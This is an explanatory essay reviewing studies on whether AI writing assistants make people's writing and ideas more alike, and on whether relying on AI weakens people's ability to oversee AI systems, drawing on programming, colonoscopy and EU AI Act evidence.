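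To measure how AI-like the messages were, Doshi and Li used two language models, one trained only on pre-2022 text and one more recent. If the recent model predicted someone's messages much better than the older one, they counted the messages as more AI-like. By this measure, 18% of people moved towards AI style, while 21% stayed distant from it or moved away. Another 41% fell in between and talked more about AI, and the rest fitted none of these groups.

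One weakness of the measure is that a recent model will also be better at predicting new slang and the names of new games. Doshi and Li balanced the topics across the two periods, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. They also didn't know who used AI. Even without AI, some people's scores would rise and others' would fall, so finding groups that moved in different directions doesn't show that people were responding to AI. Comparing messages from 2021 with those from early 2022 would show how much of this movement is normal.

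The supervised essays that Chen's students wrote without AI at the start and end of the eight-week study could also provide a better test of whether the students with open access moved further from their earlier style, and closer to ChatGPT's, than the students without AI. Eight weeks is a short time for habits to change, and the essays may be too short for Delta to work well on each student. But the comparison would avoid hidden AI use, which is possible in the coursework and the chat messages.

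## Whether different people's writing is becoming alike

Homogenization means that texts by different people become more alike. It is a property of a group of texts, and it can increase even while every text improves. Individual styles could fade without homogenization if assistants pulled each writer in a different direction, because the texts would still differ from one another as much as before.

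Suppose three residents write to the council about plans to close a library. One describes learning to read there, one compares the library's costs with those of a new car park, and one sends a sarcastic poem. If they had used an assistant, all three would have opened by saying the library is at the heart of the community, listed the same kinds of users and asked politely for a meeting. Suppose also that readers rate each letter out of 10, and a program scores how similar each pair is, from 0 to 1.

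| | Without an assistant | With an assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating of letter A | 5 | 7 |
| Rating of letter B | 6 | 7 |
| Rating of letter C | 4 | 6 |
| Similarity of A and B | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Similarity of A and C | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of B and C | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Average similarity | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Each resident has sent a better letter, but a councillor who reads all three learns less than before because none of them mentions the car park any more.

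### Phrases, embeddings and spread

The last row of the table is the average pairwise similarity:

average pairwise similarity = sum of the similarities of all pairs ÷ number of pairs

A program can measure how alike a set of texts is by scoring the similarity of every pair, which means 4,950 comparisons for 100 texts. The result depends on how the program scores similarity. Counting shared phrases detects repeated wording but misses the similarity between two letters that make the same point in different words. Comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of the texts, also detects shared content. But it combines topic, argument and tone into a single score, so researchers can't tell from the score which of them has converged.

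Researchers can also measure a feature of style in each text and check whether the values have moved closer together. For example, three writers whose sentences average 12, 18 and 27 words have become more alike if an assistant brings those averages to 17, 19 and 21. In Van Nuenen's study, the AI-revised stories converged on most of the features measured.

All these measures depend on topic and length. Two strangers' letters about a library will resemble each other more than either resembles a letter about a boiler, so a fair comparison keeps the topics the same. Phrase counts are especially easy to get wrong. While working on *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, a study of conference papers, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) first found that papers shared fewer and fewer phrases over the years. The decline appeared only because they were comparing 31 papers from early years with 9 from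 recent ones, and a larger set shares more phrases by chance. After they fixed this, the most widely shared phrases of 2020 came from the publisher's copyright notice.

### The first experiments

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers to write 300 short opinion essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with suggestions from GPT-3, and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on people's feedback. Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions they requested, and each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays written with it.

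Padmakumar and He had another model summarise each essay as a list of key points, then measured how much each list overlapped in wording with the lists for other essays on the same topic. The average overlap was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT, about 8%, was statistically significant. The increase in repeated phrases was larger in relative terms. In essays written alone, 0.9% of five-word sequences had already appeared somewhere in the collection, compared with 2.3% in essays written with InstructGPT.

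The extra similarity came mainly from the model's text. When a writer asked for help, InstructGPT's five suggestions resembled one another more than GPT-3's did. In the parts people typed themselves, phrases recurred no more often than in essays written without AI help. These results suggest that feedback training, rather than AI help in general, caused the similarity, and that people's own wording didn't change, at least within one session.

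In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for young readers. They randomly assigned each writer to have no AI help, the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered AI. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness, meaning roughly how publishable they were, than stories by writers without AI. Writers who had scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most.

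The stories by people with access to AI were also more alike. On a 100-point scale of embedding similarity, each story was 0.9 points closer to its group's average when writers could request one idea, and 0.7 points closer when they could request five. These shifts are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among stories written without AI. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers get a narrower choice of stories.

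An assistant could make different people's writing more alike either by making each person's ideas repetitive or by giving different people the same ideas. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, could distinguish the two because each of their 33 participants listed many ideas (1,271 in total) for tasks such as making a stuffed toy more fun. Everyone used ChatGPT for half the tasks and Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with prompts such as "Turn it upside down", for the other half. Each person's own ideas were about equally varied with either tool, but different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT. Part of that difference may come from the cards increasing variety, since the study had no condition without any aid.

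### Indian and American writers

A group's writing can converge on a midpoint between its members or on the habits of some of them. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and the fourth was a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

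The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them (d = 0.44). Suggestions also made texts from the same country more alike, but by less. Agarwal and colleagues then compared assisted writers from each country with unassisted writers from the other to see which country's writing moved more towards the other's. Suggestions moved Indian texts towards unassisted American writing (d = 0.22) more than they moved American texts towards unassisted Indian writing (d = 0.12).

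The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Most Indian participants ignored these and wrote about what they liked, but their descriptions still changed. Those who wrote about Diwali without the assistant mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, whereas those who used it tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which would suit almost any festival.

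The leave requests contain few such cultural references, so they are a better test of style. A program trained to tell Indian from American authors classified 83% of the unassisted emails correctly but only 60% of the assisted ones. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the suggestions reduced errors about equally in both countries.

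The very small p-values in this study are misleading because the statistical test treats each similarity score as independent. The 2,784 scores for unassisted pairs come from only 53 people, so one person with an unusual style affects dozens of scores. The evidence that suggestions made the texts more alike is still fairly convincing, since several measures show it, but it is weaker for the claim that Indian writers moved further than American ones. That difference is small, and Agarwal and colleagues don't report a direct test of it.

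### How large the effect is, and when it disappears

*Generative AI and Creativity*, a 2025 meta-analysis, estimated from only six measurements that AI help reduced diversity by 0.86 standard deviations. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) used 61 measurements from 19 studies and found a much smaller effect of 0.33.

The effect also varies by task. It was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker for very open-ended tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a paperclip (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*).

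How people use the assistant matters too. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), stories written with AI were no more alike in genre than stories written without it, as long as people took part in finding ideas and outlining. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment. The researchers had a model produce 300 plots while playing ten different characters, then offered these plots to writers. The resulting stories were about as varied as stories written without AI. Doshi and Hauser's result may therefore be due in good part to everyone getting ideas from the same model with the same instructions.

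### Forty-four years of conference papers

Experiments show how assistants can affect a group of texts, but not whether published writing is becoming more alike. Kosch and colleagues analysed all 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. The 2024 edition was the first whose authors could have written with ChatGPT.

Between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, the papers' words became longer and their readability fell more than between any earlier pair of neighbouring three-year periods. A program could distinguish papers from before and after 2024 fairly well using function words alone, so new research topics can't fully explain the change. But the shift towards longer words began around 2021 or 2022, before authors had ChatGPT. Utami and Sasano found that traces of authors' native languages were also fading from research abstracts before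 then.

Kosch and colleagues conclude that the prose in CHI papers did not homogenize, partly on the evidence that vocabulary became more varied and sentence lengths did not become more uniform. But both measures describe variety within a paper, and homogenization is a loss of differences between papers. The stories in Van Nuenen's study became less individual even though their vocabulary also became more varied.

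Counting the phrases that papers share is a more direct test. From 2009 to 2020, between 0.37% and 0.41% of the distinct four-word phrases in each year's sample of 25 papers appeared in more than one paper. The share was 0.42% to 0.45% in every year from 2021 to 2025, then fell to 0.39% in 2026. If AI were making the papers more alike, the share should have started rising later than 2021 and been highest in 2026. This is decent evidence against a large effect on shared phrasing, though the papers could still have become more alike in structure or argument.

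Single words are an even less reliable guide. "Delve" was about nine times as common in CHI papers in 2024 as in 2022, but it was back at its old level by 2026. It also rose and then fell in the psychology students' reports. "Underscore" kept rising in the CHI papers. Geng and Trotta, cited by Kosch and colleagues, found that several such words declined in research papers in early 2024, once people knew them as signs of AI.

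*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examines Reddit posts, news and research papers. When language models polished such texts, the texts became more alike in complexity, and it became harder to infer an author's age, gender, politics or personality from them. In a 2025 preprint, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani report that the same study also found style becoming less varied on Reddit itself.

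### More machine text, or changed people?

Even if posts on Reddit are converging, the people who write them may not be. A collection becomes more uniform if machines write more of it, as a simple formula shows:

average similarity = (1 − p)² × H + 2p(1 − p) × X + p² × M

Here p is the share of texts that a machine wrote, H is the similarity between two human texts, M between two machine texts, and X between one of each. Suppose H and X are both 0.40 and M is 0.60. If machines write half the texts, average similarity rises from 0.40 to 0.45, even though nobody's own writing has changed.

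The same formula shows why convergence is easy to miss. If machines write 10% of the texts, average similarity is 0.402, a rise too small for most studies to detect. Kosch and colleagues cite an estimate by Liang and colleagues that up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of AI modification by late 2024. Even if a machine had written all of those papers, average similarity would be only 0.41.

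Speech avoids this problem, since people in conversation can't paste in a model's sentences. According to Kosch and colleagues, Yakura and colleagues found that words typical of ChatGPT also became more common in spontaneous academic talk on podcasts. Yakura and colleagues compared the trend with a synthetic control, which uses comparison data to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT. This is some of the best evidence that people have picked up vocabulary from models. But academics who say "delve" more often may still differ as much as before in the rest of what they say, and the word may become less common in speech, as it did in CHI papers.

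### Tests after the assistant is gone

Withdrawal tests can also show whether people's ideas stay alike. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 college students did creative tasks over five days, some with ChatGPT and some without. Everyone then worked without it on days 7 and 30. The students who had used ChatGPT lost the advantage in creativity it had given them, but their ideas were still more alike than those of the other students.

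If this result holds up, it is important because it would mean that the similarity persists after people stop using the assistant. But 61 students in two groups is a small sample, and students who had seen similar ChatGPT answers may have reused them. The day-30 test was also a follow-up survey rather than a laboratory session, which makes hidden AI use harder to rule out. De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs of a lasting effect when they pooled the few studies that later tested people on new tasks, but they call the evidence preliminary. Nobody has yet shown that years of using an assistant make people's unassisted writing more alike.

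### Does thought narrow along with wording?

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) think the loss goes beyond wording. In the published version of *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, they argue that models trained to predict text favour common patterns over rare ones, and that the training data overrepresent wealthy, English-speaking populations. Further training on human feedback reduces variety again. Hundreds of millions of people then use the same few models, and their AI-influenced texts become training data for later models.

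Sourati and colleagues argue that models narrow people's opinions and ways of reasoning as well as their language. In their view, books and search engines also spread ideas widely, but readers had to work those ideas into their own thinking, whereas a language model supplies finished reasoning. They also worry that models' tendency to reason in explicit steps will discourage more intuitive approaches. People who avoid AI may be affected too, because, as Sourati says in Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, someone surrounded by people who think and speak in one way would feel pressure to join them. The researchers argue that this would make groups worse at solving problems, because groups benefit from members who approach a problem differently.

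There is less evidence that people's reasoning is becoming alike than that their wording is. Longer words and more frequent use of "underscore" are weak evidence of how people think, since two economists can write in the same polished style and still disagree. The essay experiments provide stronger evidence. Writing with InstructGPT made people's key points more alike, and heavy users in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues more often ended up neutral. But these findings come from what people wrote in one assisted essay, and they may not have held the same views the next day. Few researchers have studied the structure of arguments. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly measured words or ideas and ignored features such as depth of argument. Sourati and colleagues raise a possible risk to intuitive reasoning but don't show that people who use AI reason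 more linearly than before.

Some convergence is also useful. A nurse reading twenty handover notes wants them all in the same order, and Sourati and colleagues accept that a standard language can make communication easier and reduce bias against people who write in a nonstandard dialect. But they add that individual wording carries information too. For example, people at risk of Alzheimer's disease may start to drop small words or repeat themselves, and an assistant that tidies their messages could hide an early sign of the illness. So whether convergence does harm depends on what the reader needs from the text, and it matters more to the councillor with three identical arguments for a library than to the nurse.

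Writers may also turn against a style once they recognise it. The decline of "delve" and the return of shared phrases at CHI to their earlier level are both consistent with this, though newer models may just use the word less. Dropping a few telltale words is also much easier than finding an argument the model didn't suggest. Anderson and colleagues propose helping people find such arguments by showing them what a model tends to suggest, so that they can avoid it.

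The remaining hope for keeping people's writing distinct is that models become more varied. Padmakumar and He found that GPT-3 could supply a third of an essay without making essays measurably more alike. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a mathematical model of writers who gradually adapt to an assistant, and concludes that personalised assistants can preserve differences between people under some conditions. Switching between companies' products may not help much, though. Dolan describes an experiment by Wenger and Kenett in which 22 chatbots gave more similar answers to creativity tests than 102 people did. When the researchers increased the randomness of the chatbots' output, it turned into nonsense.

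Giving a model different characters to play worked better for story plots, but the variety then came from the plots, not the writers. An assistant could do the same for the three residents by giving one an argument about costs, another a childhood memory and the third a joke. The councillor would get three different letters again, but wouldn't learn what any of the residents thought about the library.

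## Would weaker writers be weaker overseers of AI?

If three hundred residents write about the library instead of three, the councillor will probably read an AI-written summary, and someone will have to judge whether it is fair. An overseer is a person responsible for judging, correcting or stopping what an AI system does. Some researchers worry that people who hand their thinking to AI will do this job badly. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, make the case for programming, where engineers can check AI-written code only if they understand code themselves. The same argument about writing has four premises:

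1. Overseeing AI draws on abilities that writing exercises, such as following an argument, noticing what is missing and stating an objection.
2. Routine use of a writing assistant weakens these abilities or keeps them from forming.
3. The loss is large and lasting enough to make people worse at oversight.
4. Neither AI tools that help with checking nor the way institutions organise oversight makes up for it.

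The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a 24% chance. The closest direct evidence comes from programmers and doctors, so how closely their work resembles writing also matters.

### Checking, composing and noticing what is missing

Suppose a company uses an AI system to rank job applicants, and a recruiter has to approve each rejection. The system rejects one applicant for a lack of management experience. The recruiter has to follow that reasoning, notice that it leaves out the applicant's five years of running warehouse shifts, and explain the mistake clearly enough for someone to act on it. People who write unaided practise these skills when they revise, because they have to ask whether the evidence supports the claim and how an opponent would reply.

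One objection, that checking is easier than composing, is convincing for errors that are visible on the page. Most people can tell that a joke isn't funny without being able to write a better one, and the recruiter can compare a date with the applicant's CV without any talent for prose. The objection is less convincing for omissions. Nothing in the system's reasons points to the missing warehouse job, so the recruiter has to think to ask what else the applicant has done, which is close to what a writer does when planning.

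Writing also involves many skills that an overseer doesn't need. A recruiter who can no longer spell "liaison" is no worse at spotting an unfair rejection, and many people who write awkwardly in a second language argue very well. So the argument has to be about ideas and reasoning, the deeper layers in Chen's scheme, and a fall in overall essay scores would be poor evidence for it. Recruiters also practise reasoning in other ways, for example when they argue with colleagues about a shortlist.

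Programming offers some evidence that people who are good at producing something are also good at checking it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* reports an experiment in which 35 people searched short programs for planted errors. Each extra point of self-rated coding ability, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 37% less time per error. But people with more years of professional experience searched slightly more slowly. The link with ability may come from something that helps with both writing and checking code, such as general reasoning. If so, people who stopped producing code or text wouldn't necessarily get worse at checking it.

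### Programmers learning a new library

In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who had worked with AI averaged 50% on a quiz, while those who had worked without it averaged 67%. All 52 used Python at least once a week, and none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned who got an assistant, which ran on GPT-4o and could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took the 14-question quiz without AI.

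Shen and Tamkin chose the questions with oversight in mind. They tested whether participants understood the concepts, could read code, and could find and explain errors in it. They left out writing code because people can easily look up the syntax.

The gap was large (d = 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average programmer who worked alone did better than about 77% of those who used AI. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than 17, but the conclusion is the same.

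The gap in quiz scores between people with and without AI was widest for debugging and narrowest for reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI running into more errors and having to fix them. That group scored higher even though four of its 26 members didn't finish the second task in time. The debugging gap is worrying because debugging is probably the part of the quiz most like oversight. But Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare types of question, and the 14-question quiz had only a few of each type.

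Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted 24 AI users by how they had worked. Twelve had asked about concepts or had the assistant explain its code, and they averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. The other twelve had relied on the assistant to write or debug the code, and they averaged about 33%. People chose how to work, so better programmers may simply have asked better questions. Still, the gap suggests that some ways of practicing with AI teach people what they need, as seemed to happen for the essay writers who committed to a position before using it.

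Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The quiz didn't test the skills they already had. Tom Smykowski objects that the result is about learning something new, not about programmers in general (reported in InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic adds that a quiz taken minutes after the task may not predict long-term skill.

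The result applies best to people who are new to a subject. A recruiter who has just joined an engineering firm and has AI summarise every CV may never learn which qualifications matter. The finding about debugging applies less well to writing, because unaided writing probably teaches less fault-finding than unaided programming does. A faulty program often crashes or prints an error message, so programmers who work without AI get constant practice at finding faults. A weak argument gives no such signal, and someone can leave the main objection out of their reports for years without noticing. People may therefore lose less by giving up unaided writing.

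### Errors in one's own AI-written code

Sometimes the person checking a text is the one who had AI produce it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (November 2026), each participant wrote one short program alone, produced another with a language model, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked participants to find them without AI. Participants hadn't known in advance that they would have to do this.

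| | Own code | Code produced with a model | Unseen code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Wrong markings | 3 of 127 | 4 of 116 | 17 of 134 |

The unseen program contained five errors and the others four, so the times are not strictly comparable. Still, people clearly understood code they had produced with a model better than code they had never seen, though not as well as code they had written themselves.

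Memory explains a good part of this. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own program, but for only 34% of those in the program they had produced with the model. The experiment therefore measured how familiar people were with a particular program. Because everyone worked in all three ways, it can't show whether regular AI use makes someone worse at finding errors in general.

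The model saved people about ten minutes of programming, but they didn't obviously use that time to test the result more thoroughly. Ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially. One, whose code had passed the supplied tests, called any remaining trouble "a problem for my future self". People who had copied more of the model's code tended to take longer to find the errors.

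More automated tools may leave people with even less understanding. The same paper cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding agent, which carries out much of the work by itself, did substantially worse on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

This carries over to writing fairly directly. Many ChatGPT users in the MIT study couldn't quote the essays they had just finished, and people who don't remember a sentence are less likely to notice that a figure in it is wrong. Reading the draft closely may be an easy remedy, since it would take only part of the time the assistant saves. The problem is also smaller for overseers like the recruiter, who check text they had no part in producing. That text is new to them whether or not they use an assistant for their own writing.

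### Doctors working without AI again

The best-known evidence that skilled people get worse comes from a Polish colonoscopy study, in which doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 examinations without AI, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis.

The researchers compared two periods and had no group of doctors who went without AI throughout. Patients in the later period may have had fewer growths to find, or the doctors may have been busier. Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention, though a missed growth is equally bad for the patient either way. According to Scientific American, the doctors had the system on some days and not on others, and the researchers suggest that people used to such tools become less motivated and less focused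 without them.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The rate among the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but almost all of this rise disappeared after adjusting for which doctors did most of the later examinations.

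Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian team suggests that both results could be right because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days during the period when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore fade once people go back to working alone.

But the Norwegian study doesn't rule out a lasting loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI also hadn't raised their detection rate, so they may never have come to rely on it.

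Looking for growths on a screen is a visual task that doctors repeat many times a day, so neither study can show how much reasoning ability a writer might lose. But the problem of switching back and forth probably carries over. A recruiter used to a system that flags doubtful rejections may read less carefully on a day when it flags nothing.

The evidence on writing doesn't show how long the loss lasts either. People who adopted an AI essay reasoned worse 15 to 20 minutes later, but nobody tested them again. The Chinese pupils who lost much more over two years were still learning. The worry about oversight is therefore more plausible for people who will become overseers in ten years than for today's experienced overseers.

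Beginners may also learn things that are wrong. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes a Nature Medicine article on "mis-skilling", in which a trainee accepts an AI's error and remembers it as a fact. An overseer trained this way would share some of the system's mistakes and confidently approve them. So far, this concern is based on theories of learning, and the article acknowledges the lack of direct evidence from medical training.

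### AI checkers and second readers

Even a large and lasting loss of skill would matter less if something else caught the errors, and AI can sometimes do this. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with almost 106,000 women. People reading the scans with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, in which two people read each scan. The reading workload fell by 44%. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear, so the extra detections didn't come from flagging more healthy women. With help this good, an overseer could lose some skill and still catch more than an unaided expert.

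AI has been less helpful with open-ended reasoning. In the only randomised trial of this that Sánchez found, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors could have gained much more from it than they did. They may have asked the wrong questions, or failed to recognise when its answer was better than theirs.

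AI advice can also do harm. Sánchez describes studies in which people read scans much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In another trial, faulty advice misled doctors despite their training in AI literacy.

That result is relevant to the reply that overseers mainly need new skills. Regular users could be better overseers in some respects, because it is useful to know how models fail. A recruiter who uses chatbots every day may know that they invent references and check one immediately, while a colleague who has never used one might not think of it. But judging whether a rejection is fair also takes an understanding of the job. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor in it had been trained.

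A checker that resembles the system under review can also share that system's errors. If the model that ranks applicants gives no weight to warehouse work, a second copy of it probably won't either.

Institutions can instead add a second person. Suppose a strong overseer catches 80% of errors and a weaker one catches 60%. Two weaker overseers who miss errors independently would both miss 16% of them (0.4 × 0.4), so together they would catch 84%, more than the strong overseer alone. They would also raise more false alarms. If each independently objects to 20% of sound decisions, at least one will object to 36%. The gain disappears if both miss the same errors, which could happen if using the same assistant has made them think alike.

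Second readers also have to do the reading themselves. The AI-written peer reviews showed that an institution can forbid people to delegate a judgement and still receive one generated by a model and submitted under a person's name.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in education and employment. It would cover the recruiter's approval of rejections but not the recruiter's use of a chatbot to write ordinary emails. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must design such a system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

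- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires anyone to measure whether overseers can find errors without help. Yet IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports specialists' warnings that oversight depends on a person who can recognise when something is wrong.

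These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Garrigues gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. The EU's stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to assess whether systems comply.

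The same regulation relaxed the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Suppliers and users of AI previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that literacy. Literacy alone may not be enough anyway, since faulty advice misled the doctors.

### A direct test with planted errors

Researchers could test overseers directly instead of relying on comparisons with coding and colonoscopy. They would recruit people who have written with an assistant on most working days for several years, and match each with someone of similar age, education, occupation and subject knowledge who has hardly used one. Ideally, they would also match people on texts they wrote before 2022, in case the regular users were weaker writers to begin with. Both groups would then judge the same AI-written drafts without help.

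Some drafts would be sound, and others would contain errors, such as a figure that contradicts the table above it, a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, or an omission like the warehouse job. Participants would have to explain each objection, so lucky guesses wouldn't count. Since the aim is to measure ability, the researchers would tell everyone to look for errors. Adding a few human-written drafts would show whether regular users do better only on AI text, whose typical faults they know.

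Participants would need supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter instructions, about a quarter of the group without AI still did. The test would also need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.28 standard deviations, the size of the gap in the essay experiment.

Having each participant write a short essay without an assistant would help test whether writing and oversight draw on the same abilities. If people who argued well in their essays were no better at finding errors than people who argued badly, there would be much less reason to worry about oversight, even if assistants do affect people's writing. Regular users could then go without an assistant for a month and take a second test with new drafts. If the gap closed, it would look more like the temporary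 loss that the Norwegian team suspects than like deskilling.

### Lost ability or fewer objections?

People may let an error pass because they missed it or because they suspected it but decided not to object. Counting only the errors they catch can't separate these possibilities, so signal detection theory also counts false alarms, meaning objections to passages that are fine. It assumes that faulty passages seem more suspicious on average and that a reader objects when suspicion passes some threshold. A reader who raises the threshold catches fewer errors but also has fewer false alarms.

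Sensitivity measures how well the reader can tell faulty passages from sound ones:

sensitivity = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of false alarms)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. About 80% of the curve lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above the average, so z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Errors caught | False alarms | Calculation | Sensitivity |
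| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-users | 80% | 20% | 0.84 − (−0.84) | 1.68 |
| Regular users, if they have lost ability | 60% | 20% | 0.25 − (−0.84) | 1.09 |
| Regular users, if they are reluctant to object | 60% | 8% | 0.25 − (−1.41) | 1.66 |

In both scenarios, regular users miss 40% of the errors. If they are only reluctant to object, they can still tell sound passages from faulty ones almost as well as non-users can. More authority might help them, and so might the combination of pay and feedback that led Shaw and Nave's participants to reject more wrong answers. If they have lost the ability to tell the passages apart, they need practice, and encouraging them to object more would mostly produce more false alarms.

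The code experiment is a rough example with real data. Participants found fewer errors in the code they had produced with a model than in their own, but they made about as many wrong markings (four, against three in their own code). If they had simply been more reluctant to mark anything, the wrong markings should have become rarer too. But there were so few wrong markings that the result is only a hint that people understood the code produced with a model less well.

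The test should also include far more sound drafts than faulty ones, because people who rarely meet an error may stop expecting one. When errors are rare, some reluctance to object may be sensible. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rejections are unfair. An overseer who performs like the non-users in the table would catch 16 of them and object to 196 fair ones. A reluctant overseer would catch 12 and object to about 78 fair ones. If every objection takes an hour to investigate, the company may prefer the reluctant overseer, but four more applicants would unfairly lose their chance of a job.
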